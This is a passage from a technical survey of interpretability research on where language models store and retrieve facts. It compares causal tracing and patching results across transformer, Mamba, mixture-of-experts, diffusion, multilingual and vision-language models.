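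The knockout measure makes conclusions about storage still harder to draw because it counts any word connected with the subject. For the Space Needle, "tower" could count as well as "Seattle". A model that never assembled the name from its tokens would produce fewer related words regardless of where it stores the fact. Setting outputs to zero can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the missing information.

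Choe and colleagues tested whether the Qwen result arises because attention combines the pieces of a name. They used 100 sentences with single-token subjects, which leave no pieces to combine. Even so, restoration effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version were more concentrated in early attention than in GPT-type models. The token after the subject also gained importance in all the models they tested this way.

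This is the best evidence that Qwen's early attention does more than join tokens into names, but it has two possible explanations. The words before a single-token subject are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and the causal mask hides the words after it, so any difference in the attention output at the subject must come from the subject token itself. Attention may turn that token into facts about the subject, or it may only pass on a transformed copy of the uncorrupted token, from which the MLPs above can identify the subject. The first MLP in GPT-2 models probably has its large effect for the second reason.

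### Irregular cases

Several models don't fit a simple division between families. In GPT-2 Large, early attention contributed significantly to restoration along with the MLPs, but the other GPT-2 models showed no comparable effect. Llama 3.2 3B had no clear attention effect in the restoration test, yet knocking out its early attention layers caused a clear drop in related words. The larger Llama 3.1 8B showed the usual drop when early MLPs were knocked out. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent knockout results, which Choe and colleagues left for later work. Some of these irregularities may be chance, since each model was tested on only 100 sentences, but they make it risky to treat the contribution of early attention as unique to Qwen.

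The other DeepSeek models mostly resemble the models they come from. The restoration test showed effects for both modules in the Qwen-based versions and no clear attention effect in the Llama-based one. Whatever causes this difference therefore seems to persist through further training on reasoning.

Choe and colleagues compared several design features but found no single cause of the difference between the model families. MLP width does not separate the families, since Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, Qwen2.5-14B has 13,824 and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 8,960. The total number of attention heads does not separate them either, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights, and both have far larger vocabularies than GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that the difference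 comes from an interaction between such design choices and how the models were trained.

### What would settle the dispute over Qwen

Park and Jo ran causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2026, using noise and ten-layer windows and normalising the effect for each fact. They found that the MLPs at the last subject token were the primary early site and that early attention played a secondary role.

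The two studies' findings may differ less than their conclusions suggest. Choe and colleagues draw their main contrast from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they also report contributions from both modules for the Qwen family as a whole. The remaining dispute is over which module contributes more and what attention contributes.

Another study suggests that early attention also matters outside the Qwen family. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, examined three Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 100 correctly answered questions for each. They estimated each module's effect, rather than restoring every module in turn, by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that output. In every model, both early MLPs and early attention scored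 highly across the subject tokens. These scores can't be used to rank the two modules at the last subject token, because they cover the whole name, including tokens where attention has to combine its parts, and ignore whether a module helps or hinders the answer.

Venhoff and colleagues also have more direct evidence for the MLPs in Llama. They studied LLaVA models, which connect an image encoder to a Llama model, and picked questions that Llama answered correctly from a name but LLaVA answered wrongly from a picture. Copying Llama's early MLP outputs for the name into LLaVA corrected 35% of these answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Those outputs evidently help with recall, though most of the errors remained.

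To settle the ranking in Qwen, researchers would first have to trace the same version of the model on the same prompts, with the same windows and normalisation. They should use token replacement as well as noise. Zhang and Nanda found that noise gives a higher MLP peak than token replacement in GPT-2 XL, and noise hardly reveals the early attention effects that Li and Janson found with a learned constant. Part of the apparent difference between GPT and Qwen may therefore come from how well noise reveals early attention effects in each model.

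Restoring the early attention outputs at the last subject token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs could show what attention contributes. If the answer still recovered, attention would have supplied something that later tokens can use without those MLPs. If it did not, attention would probably have supplied only the subject's identity, or part of it. Single-token subjects would make the result easier to interpret, because attention would not need to assemble a name from several tokens. A fairer knockout would replace a module's outputs with those for another subject, instead of zeros, and measure the logit of the correct answer. These experiments would show whether attention or the MLPs compute what the later tokens use, but not which weights store the fact.

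### Newer and larger models

Researchers have applied causal interventions to several models released in 2025. Besides Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the DeepSeek models, Yan and colleagues included Qwen3-1.7B in their study of components that matter jointly. There appears to be no published causal trace of factual recall in a dense model released in 2026. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token, unlike the mixture-of-experts models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*.)

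*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) examines facts about groups of drugs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Restoring MLP outputs in ten-layer windows had consistently positive effects in layers 0 to 10 of 32, which agrees with the depths found in other studies. Contrary to the usual pattern, the effects were much larger at the middle tokens of a drug group's name than at the last one, so the last subject token is not a safe default for specialised vocabulary. Perhaps the earlier tokens already identify the group, as "Windows" identifies the maker of "Windows Media Player".

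Since 2022, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, appears to have remained the largest dense model with a published causal trace of factual recall. Most later work uses models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

The method can also be used on larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies activation patching to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B to study how they prepare rhymes. It compares prompts in which a line of verse ends in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and tests whether copying activations between them changes the rhyme in the next line. In both families, copying the state at the rhyming word changes the rhyme even in small models. In Gemma 3, copying the state at the line break also has a strong effect, but only in the 27B model. The 4B and 12B versions show no sign of this effect. Since a site can appear in a large model but not in smaller ones from the same family,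 tracing small models is an uncertain guide to factual recall in much larger ones.

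## Tracing in Mamba, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Nearly all the traces so far come from dense transformers that process text from left to right. Researchers have also traced models with other designs, which helps show which features the early site depends on. Mamba has no separate MLPs, so the early site should be missing there if it depends on them. It should also be missing from diffusion models, which process a sentence in both directions, if it depends on the causal mask.

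### Mamba

Mamba is a recurrent language model. It carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced Mamba-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

Each Mamba layer has a single block in place of the attention module and the MLP. For token $i$, the block adds the following output to the hidden state:

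$$o_i^{(l)} = W_o\big(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, as attention does in a transformer. The gate $g$ depends only on the hidden state of the current token. The block multiplies the two entry by entry, so the gate scales each entry of $s$. The matrix $W_o$ then maps the product back into the residual stream.

Sharma and colleagues corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with another, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. For example, they might replace Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played", where the original answer is "basketball". They traced 400 facts from six relations, including capital cities and company headquarters, and normalised the effects.

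Restoring single hidden states revealed both sites. As in GPT models, the early site was at the last subject token in the early to middle layers. Up to about layer 46, restoring a state there had a strong effect, while restoring one at the end of the prompt had almost none. Above that layer, the effect at the subject abruptly disappeared, and restoring a state at the end of the prompt recovered the answer almost completely.

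When the parts of Mamba's block are restored in ten-layer windows, none has an effect only at the early site, as MLP outputs do in Pythia. The full output $o$ has strong effects at both sites, while $s$ has strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models. The gate has more effect at the early site than at the late one, but even there the effect is very weak.

The multiplication inside the block may explain why neither part stands out at the early site. With asterisks for the corrupted run, the change that restoration has to produce within one layer is

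$$s \otimes g - s_* \otimes g_* = (s - s_*) \otimes g_* + s_* \otimes (g - g_*) + (s - s_*) \otimes (g - g_*)$$

Restoring $s$ alone gives the first term, restoring $g$ alone gives the second, and the third appears only when both are restored. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of $o$ and still found a high value at the early site. They attribute the remainder to $W_o$, but the third term could also produce it.

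They also repeated the severing test. When they restored a hidden state at the last subject token below about layer 27 and held the later block outputs at their corrupted values, the effect fell considerably. Severing only $g$ or only $s$ reduced it less, as expected, since severing $o$ removes the contributions of both. Blocks in the lower two fifths of Mamba therefore compute something at this token that the restored answer depends on, as the middle MLPs do in GPT-2 XL. The test doesn't localize that computation to one part of the block.

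In a further experiment, on 700 facts, Sharma and colleagues replaced what a token passes on to later tokens with an average value, ten layers at a time. Blocking all the subject tokens in this way did the most damage in the lowest layers, where Mamba has to assemble the subject's name, and in layers 43 to 48, where information about the subject moves to the later tokens. Blocking only the last subject token did damage around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the full name has to be assembled by then.

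The early site therefore requires neither attention nor separate MLPs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this site comes from the training task. A model that reads left to right cannot recognise a subject until the end of its name, and every later token can use whatever the model recalls there. They expect other left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern.

The Pythia results also bear on the dispute over noise. Pythia's early MLP site appears when the subject is replaced instead of corrupted with noise, unlike the MLP peak in Zhang and Nanda's traces of GPT-2 XL. However, the Pythia traces used windows of ten layers, while Zhang and Nanda used five.

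### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* covers two such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two.

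The researchers restored outputs only at the final position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They therefore studied how experts contribute at that position and did not test the early site.

They added noise to the subject and measured recovery as the logit difference between the true object and the false one from CounterFact. For each model they used 256 facts, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test the choice. Restoring the complete expert output of layer 44 in Qwen3 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. In Mixtral, the chosen layer was 19, which gave a gain of 0.46, though layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts.

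To isolate one expert $e$, they computed the layer's output with and without it, keeping the router's choices fixed:

$$c_e(x) = \text{MoE}(x) - \text{MoE}_{\setminus e}(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{corrupted}})$$

They then added $\delta_e$ to the layer's corrupted output. In Qwen3, expert 69 alone gave a gain of 0.46, 51.4% of the gain from the whole layer and far more than the other active experts gave on average. The update had to come from the right fact, since updates from other facts changed the logit difference by only −0.03. But restoring this expert never made the correct answer the most likely token.

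The router selected expert 69 in 116 of the 128 clean test runs, although each expert would process only one token in 16 if the router used them evenly. An expert used this often probably helps convert information that has already arrived from the subject into a prediction, rather than storing a few particular facts.

In Mixtral, the same procedure selected expert 6, which gave a gain of only 0.10, less than the other active expert gave on average. The pair of experts that the router had picked outperformed random pairs from the same layer by 0.30, but random pairs are a weak baseline because most include an expert that neither run used and whose update is therefore zero. A stricter comparison used only experts that were active in the clean or the corrupted run. This was possible for the 70 facts where noise had changed the router's choice, and the original pair still outperformed the alternatives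 by 0.18. Recovery in Mixtral is thus specific to the routed pair, not to a single expert.

These changes in routing would make the early site harder to trace. The noise changed which experts the model used at the final position for more than half of the Mixtral facts, even though it reaches that position only indirectly. The clean and corrupted runs would probably use different experts even more often at the last subject token, where the program adds the noise directly. It is still not known whether mixture-of-experts models have an early site.

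### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model is trained on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a special mask token, and it predicts all the missing tokens at once. To generate text, it starts from a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. Its attention has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other position.

Two studies from 2026 traced LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, which was built from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Park and Jo kept close to the original method. They added noise to the subject, appended eight mask tokens to the prompt, and measured the probability of the correct answer at the first mask token in a single forward pass. For comparison, they also traced two autoregressive models of similar size and equal depth, Llama 3 8B for LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B for Dream.

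All four models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs had the largest effect, and a late site dominated by attention. Park and Jo checked the early site in the diffusion models by setting MLP outputs to zero and by calculating gradient-based scores. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

The peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. Differences in confidence could have caused this, since all four models had their highest peaks for the facts they predicted with the most confidence. Park and Jo therefore sorted the facts by the probability of the correct answer in the clean run. The table gives the highest average recovery at the early site for three of their nine groups.

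| Probability in the clean run | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

In every group, the diffusion model had a lower peak than its counterpart. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

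Without a causal mask, one would expect the effect to spread over positions. In a GPT-style model, "le" is the only token of "The Space Needle" that can attend to the whole name. In a diffusion model, "Space", "Need" and "le" can all attend to one another, so each can come to represent the tower. Restoring one leaves the others noisy, and the answer position can attend to those too. A low peak at the last subject token is therefore compatible with recall in only a few layers.

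Park and Jo also traced three more diffusion models alongside autoregressive counterparts, and found the early MLP effect within the subject's name each time. In the smallest diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, which started from the weights of GPT-2 Medium, the effect peaked at the first subject token instead of the last.

### Tracing with mask tokens

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) corrupted the subject with mask tokens instead of noise. Diffusion models are trained on masked words, so this keeps the corrupted run close to normal use. They masked only the object in the clean input, and both the subject and the object in the corrupted input. They then restored activations at the subject tokens and normalised the effects.

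In LLaDA, restoring ten-layer windows produced two peaks, one in layers 0 to 8 and one in layers 18 to 25, both mainly from MLPs. When layers were restored one at a time, only attention in layer 0 stood out, with an effect of about 0.23, while no single MLP had an effect above about 0.03. Larger parts of the early layers were then restored together.

| Restored at the subject tokens | Share of the gap recovered |
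|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8, complete | 0.936 |
| Layer 0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer 0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer 0 attention and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Restoring the first attention layer and the next eight MLPs together recovers as much as restoring the complete early block. The restored MLP outputs come from a clean run in which attention had already supplied the MLPs' input, so the figure of 0.781 doesn't show that the MLPs could produce most of the recovery without attention. Guo and colleagues describe these MLPs as looking up the fact, but the restorations show only that their outputs are sufficient for most of the recovery.

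Guo and colleagues call the second peak an artefact of stacking windows, which adds up many small contributions. That argument is incomplete, because the early MLPs also have small effects when restored one at a time. Two of their other tests distinguish the peaks better. In the first, restoring all the MLP outputs in the early peak recovered 0.917 of the gap, while restoring all those in the late peak recovered only 0.207. (The early figure includes the first MLP, unlike the 0.781 in the table.) In the second, they restored the complete early layers while holding the states in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, which reduced the effect from 0.946 to 0.019. The late layers thus seem to pass on what the early layers produce. The near-total loss also implies that the answer position receives little of this information from the subject tokens before layer 18.

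### How relation words reach the subject

In a GPT-style model such as GPT-2 XL, the causal mask hides later tokens, so the vector at "le" cannot depend on "is in downtown", and the property to recall has to be selected at later tokens. LLaDA has no causal mask, so an attention head at "le" in its first layer can read "downtown" and add a transformed copy of it to the vector there. The MLPs above then receive a vector that combines the tower with the information that a city is needed, so they could output "Seattle" alone.

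To test whether LLaDA uses this route, Guo and colleagues limited which tokens the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attention kept 84% of its effect (0.199 of 0.238) when the subject tokens could attend only to the relation words, 21% when they could attend only to the subject's own tokens, and 3% when each could attend only to itself.

These percentages are less direct evidence than they seem. The clean and corrupted runs contain the same relation words, with the same vectors at the input to layer 0. Restoring the output probably helps because a name gives different weights to the relation words than a mask token does. The test shows that the clean run's mixture of relation words helps recover the answer, but both runs could contain the basic information about the relation.

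A retrieval experiment by Guo and colleagues shows more directly that information about the relation reaches the entity's position through the first attention layer. They used the hidden state at that position to search a collection with four short texts per entity, each about a different relation. When they subtracted what the first attention layer had brought in from the relation words, the search still found the right entity every time, but it picked the right relation no more often than chance. Substituting the contribution of a different relation shifted the results toward that relation.

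The early site's position also depends on which entity is visible. When Guo and colleagues gave LLaDA the object and hid the subject, restoring early hidden states at the object tokens recovered more than 90% of the gap. The site seems to fall on whichever entity the prompt supplies, which in a GPT-style prompt is always the subject.

### How far the two diffusion studies conflict

The two studies broadly agree on the location, and Guo and colleagues start from Park and Jo's site. Their effect sizes differ greatly, mostly because they restored different things. Park and Jo's peaks come from the last subject token, while the 0.936 comes from restoring nine complete layers at the subject tokens. The type of corruption may also contribute.

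The findings on early attention are harder to reconcile. Park and Jo found that it makes a secondary contribution in Dream and Qwen2.5, and attribute the result in Dream to that model's origin in Qwen. Guo and colleagues found a strong effect from early attention at the subject tokens in both diffusion models, including LLaDA, which doesn't come from Qwen. Noise may hide this effect, as it seems to do in GPT-2 XL. Tracing the same facts with both kinds of corruption, at the last subject token and then at all the subject tokens, would show which choice matters.

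The studies also support different conclusions about how similar diffusion and autoregressive models are. Park and Jo show that the early MLPs matter at the same place in both. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that these MLPs receive different input in a diffusion model, because the relation has already reached the subject. Two models can therefore have the same early site on the grid but compute different things there.

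### Multilingual and encoder-decoder models

Sharma and colleagues' explanation implies that any model trained to read from left to right should have an early site. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found an apparent exception in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They traced two left-to-right transformers, EuroLLM-9B and XGLM-7.5B, and the 3.7-billion-parameter mT5-xl, an encoder-decoder model. mT5's encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and its decoder then writes the missing words.

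Fierro and colleagues used the standard noise, restored windows covering 12% of the layers, and based their main conclusions on logits. The prompts were in English and ten other languages, but the models recalled far fewer facts in some of them. EuroLLM completed 2,332 facts correctly in English, 1,790 in Arabic and only 42 in Japanese. The researchers left out languages with too few correct answers.

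EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, and the pattern was similar across languages. XGLM had no early site in its MLPs, even for English, or in its attention modules. The method may have missed a weak effect in XGLM because the windows were only four layers wide, although five-layer windows were enough to reveal the site in EuroLLM. Unless a different test finds an early site in XGLM, left-to-right training may make such a site likely but does not guarantee it.

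In mT5, the early site extended over all 24 encoder layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. The effect at the first token fits the results from diffusion models, since mT5's encoder also lets subject tokens attend to one another in both directions. The site may span so many layers because the decoder reads only the encoder's final states, so an MLP in any encoder layer can still contribute. In a GPT-style model, by contrast, later tokens may already have attended to the subject by the time the upper MLPs act.

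All three models also differed from GPT-2 XL at the late site, where their MLPs had strong effects as well as their attention modules. To see which modules produce the answer, Fierro and colleagues converted each module's output at the last token directly into token scores and checked whether the scores favoured the correct object. In EuroLLM and XGLM, late MLPs often favoured the correct object before any attention module did, except in English, where attention dominated as in GPT-2 XL.

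Another of their experiments suggests that the subject's representation is largely independent of language. They took the state at the end of an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", and inserted it into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. With prompts like these, inserting the state at some layers often made the model answer for the second prompt's subject, but in English. The model could use its representation of a subject from a prompt in one language to answer in another.

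### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In LLaVA, an image encoder turns the picture into several hundred vectors, which the language model processes as if they were tokens. A question such as "Which city is this building located in?" doesn't name the building, so it has no last subject token in the usual sense.

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) first added noise to all 576 of LLaVA's image tokens, but restoring activations recovered little. They then replaced "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture, and restored activations from the original question. In LLaVA-7B, restoring MLPs in layers 1 to 4 at the words referring to the picture had large effects, even one layer at a time. In a text-only model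 with the same language backbone, the corresponding layers were 4 to 7, and the effects appeared only with windows of at least five layers.

Venhoff and colleagues got a different result for three LLaVA models. They added noise to the image tokens and estimated the effects with gradients, as they had for text. The original language models had both sites when the question contained the name, but the LLaVA models built on them had only the late site when the question came with a picture. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites in both cases.

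The two studies corrupted different parts of the input, and the early effect that Basu and colleagues found probably does not show where the model recalls a fact. The picture is intact in their corrupted run, and the model answers wrongly because the question names the Taj Mahal. Restoring "this building" in the lowest layers may only direct the model back to the picture, leaving later layers to identify the building and recall its city. The first MLP in GPT-2 models probably has a large effect for a similar reason.

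Evidence from Venhoff and colleagues supports this reading. They trained linear classifiers to identify the pictured object from each layer's hidden states. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen they were accurate throughout. The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA are therefore unlikely to retrieve facts about a pictured building, because the model has not yet recognised it by those layers.

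Late recognition appears to make recall worse. Venhoff and colleagues compared answers from pictures with answers from names, counting only pictures that the model had identified correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its original language model answered 30% from names. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28% from pictures, against 30% for its language model. The models also differ in how much training they had on images, so these scores alone don't prove that the early layers are responsible. The team's copying experiment is stronger evidence. Early MLP outputs copied from a LLaVA model's original language model corrected about a third of the answers that the LLaVA model had got wrong and the language model had got right.

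## What the states at the last subject token carry

A trace can't show whether the restored state at "le" contains the city, a broader description of the Space Needle, or only its identity. The prompt's word order already narrows these possibilities.

### What the causal mask implies

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject comes before the relation, so the causal mask makes every state at "le" a function of the name alone. Let $F_l(s)$ be the state after layer $l$ for the subject $s$, and let $G$ stand for everything the model computes at later tokens. Leaving aside the other tokens of the name,

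$$h_{\text{le}}^{(l)} = F_l(s), \qquad o = G\big(F_0(s), \dots, F_L(s),\, r\big)$$

The relation $r$ enters only through $G$. If the model can also name the tower's architect, the vectors can't carry only "Seattle", and the model must select the requested property at later tokens. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) make the same point about the order of these steps in *Summing Up The Facts*.

The argument does not show how much of the computation happens in $F$, because the equation holds whether the vectors contain a set of facts about the tower or only identify it.

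This argument doesn't apply to prompts that put the relation first. In "The capital of France is", attention at "France" can read "capital", so the state there could contain "Paris" and little else. Hochman and colleagues report that most of their CounterFact prompts put the relation first, so an average trace over that dataset mixes the two cases. They found no strong effect of word order on how the models process the subject, but their sample was small. Saynova and colleagues provide better evidence. They used only subject-first prompts and still found the early MLP peak for exact recall, so the early site doesn't depend on the relation coming before the subject.

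### What reaches the end of the prompt

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the subject's state contains and how the model uses it. They used CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

In their first experiment, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in an otherwise normal run, without adding noise or restoring states. They did this in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax so that the attention weights became zero. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in lower layers. Information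 about the relation therefore reaches the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject does.

Another experiment in GPT-2 XL let the last token attend to only one of the subject tokens. The prediction usually survived if that was the last subject token, and typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability if it was another. This confirms that the last subject token is important, without relying on noise. The 60% figure for blocking the subject is somewhat inflated, however, because GPT models perform badly when they lose access to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. With that token left accessible, the largest drop was about 40%.

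Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiment separately for different kinds of prediction in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the subject reduced the probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text, and made almost no difference for predictions based on heuristics. The original 60% is probably an average over recalled facts and guesses, so it understates how much the subject's state matters for recall.

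### Attributes in the subject's state

To see what the state contains, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the model's final state and converted it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They calculated the attributes rate, the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Choe and colleagues later adapted this measure for their knockout test.

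At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions tested. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of these associations come from the layers rather than the embeddings. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark.

These tokens are related to the subject, but they aren't a list of facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the leading tokens include Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. The state seems to contain a loose set of associations in which the correct answer isn't distinguished from the others.

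Geva and colleagues then set the updates from ten consecutive MLPs or attention modules at the last subject token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP updates reduced this rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs supply most of the attributes. As with Choe and colleagues' test, the result would also fit if early MLPs only recognised the name and later layers added the associations.

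In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring a hidden state peaks at layer 15, but for the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 are still mostly words like "Jr", "Sr" and "era". Hockey terms dominate only in the list for layer 35. Either the state at layer 15 does not yet contain the relevant facts, or it contains them in a form that does not show up in the vocabulary scores. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting hidden states to vocabulary scores is less accurate in early layers. The severing test of Meng and colleagues favours the second explanation, since states from the higher layers restored the answer even when the MLPs above them could not respond.

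### How attention selects the answer

If the subject's state encodes many associations, the model must still select the right one. Geva and colleagues converted each attention module's output at the prompt's last token into vocabulary scores. The top-scoring token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. For MLP outputs at the same token, the figures were 31.3% and 41%.

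Attention does more than copy the top-ranked token in the subject's state. In GPT-2 XL, when an attention output ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was only about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. Part of the link between subject and answer may lie in the weights of the attention heads. For 30.2% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". The weights of the most active heads also contain pairs like "stadt" and "Germany" or "oglu" and "Turkish", which would support guessing from a name as well as recall. This analysis only approximates what the heads do, because it applies their weights to token embeddings rather than to the heavily processed states they receive.

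These results revise the 2022 account by Meng and colleagues. The MLPs that build up the subject's state extend into layers below the middle range they emphasised, and attention extracts an answer from that state instead of copying a finished answer. The weights of attention heads may also store some of the associations, which weakens the claim that only MLPs store facts.

Chughtai and colleagues studied individual attention heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found some that attend to the subject and extract the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". We would expect this if the head reads a general description of Jordan and has no information about the question.

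Other heads attend to the relation words and promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. MLPs also promote such answers. For the country of the Colosseum, the subject raises the scores of tokens such as "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation raises the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets the highest total because both raise its score. The model can therefore select an answer partly by adding up scores, without any single component that combines the subject with the relation.

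### How readily the state gives up different facts

A general description need not make every fact equally accessible. *Linearity of Relation Decoding* tests accessibility by replacing everything after the subject's state with one affine map per relation:

$$\text{output state} \approx \beta W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state, not its name, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. According to *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the map reproduced the model's own prediction more than 60% of the time for almost half the relations. It failed for some of the others, which suggests that the model reads those facts in a more complicated way.

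A map of this kind could succeed even if the state contained only a code identifying the subject, because the matrix might store the link between each code and its answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) makes that explanation less likely. It trained affine probes on some subjects, tested them on others, and found that the states encode many attributes linearly. A probe that had only learned which code goes with which answer would fail on new subjects, so success requires the state to represent an attribute similarly across subjects. Even so, a probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

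Which facts are available seems to depend on how strongly the subject evokes them. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested the affine map on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. The map reproduced the model's answer for 87.5% of countries when the relation was the capital, but for only 7.5% of people when it was their father. The researchers also measured how prominent each answer was among the model's likely continuations of the neutral phrase "is known for", given the subject's state. Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with the map's success, although it used no information about the relation.

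The number of possible answers also matters. People are not chiefly known for their gender, but an affine map can read it from a name because there are only two options. Still, the correlation remained after Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the number of subjects that share an answer. The state at the last subject token thus seems to carry a description in which prominent facts are easier to read than obscure ones.

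### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

Standard causal tracing adds noise only to the subject tokens. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the relation tokens, left the subject tokens intact, and restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers. With 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the important outputs were at the last relation token. The average indirect effect across all layers was 2.23% there and 0.04% at the last subject token. The contrast was similar in GPT-J, at 3.15% and 0.04%, but in Llama 2 7B the effects were only 0.06% and 0.01%.

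Liu and colleagues also found that the state at the last relation token comes to favour many possible answers to the question, such as languages after "is a native speaker of". These associations build up until about layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and depend more on MLPs than on attention. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model extracts the answer from this relational knowledge, and criticised earlier accounts for concentrating on the subject.

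The near-zero effect at the subject is weak evidence against recall there. When the subject comes first, the causal mask prevents noise in the relation from reaching it, so its states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring them changes nothing, however much the model recalls at that position. The large effect at the last relation token is also partly a result of the design, because this is the last token of the prompt, where a late site is expected.

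The experiment nevertheless illustrates Heimersheim and Nanda's point that a trace detects only the components that process the difference between its runs. Adding noise to the subject or the relation shows where the model processes that part of the prompt. Neither trace can show that recall happens at a single position, since the answer depends on both the subject and the relation. The relational associations that Liu and colleagues found are consistent with the relation heads and MLPs of Chughtai and colleagues, which promote answers of the right type before the subject determines which one is correct.

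### Neurons that identify an entity

If the early site recognises entities, some of its neurons might respond to a particular entity whatever the question. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for such neurons in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the name:

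$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its usual range. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently across the prompts. For 99% of the entities, the highest-scoring neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in layers 0 to 5 of 28.

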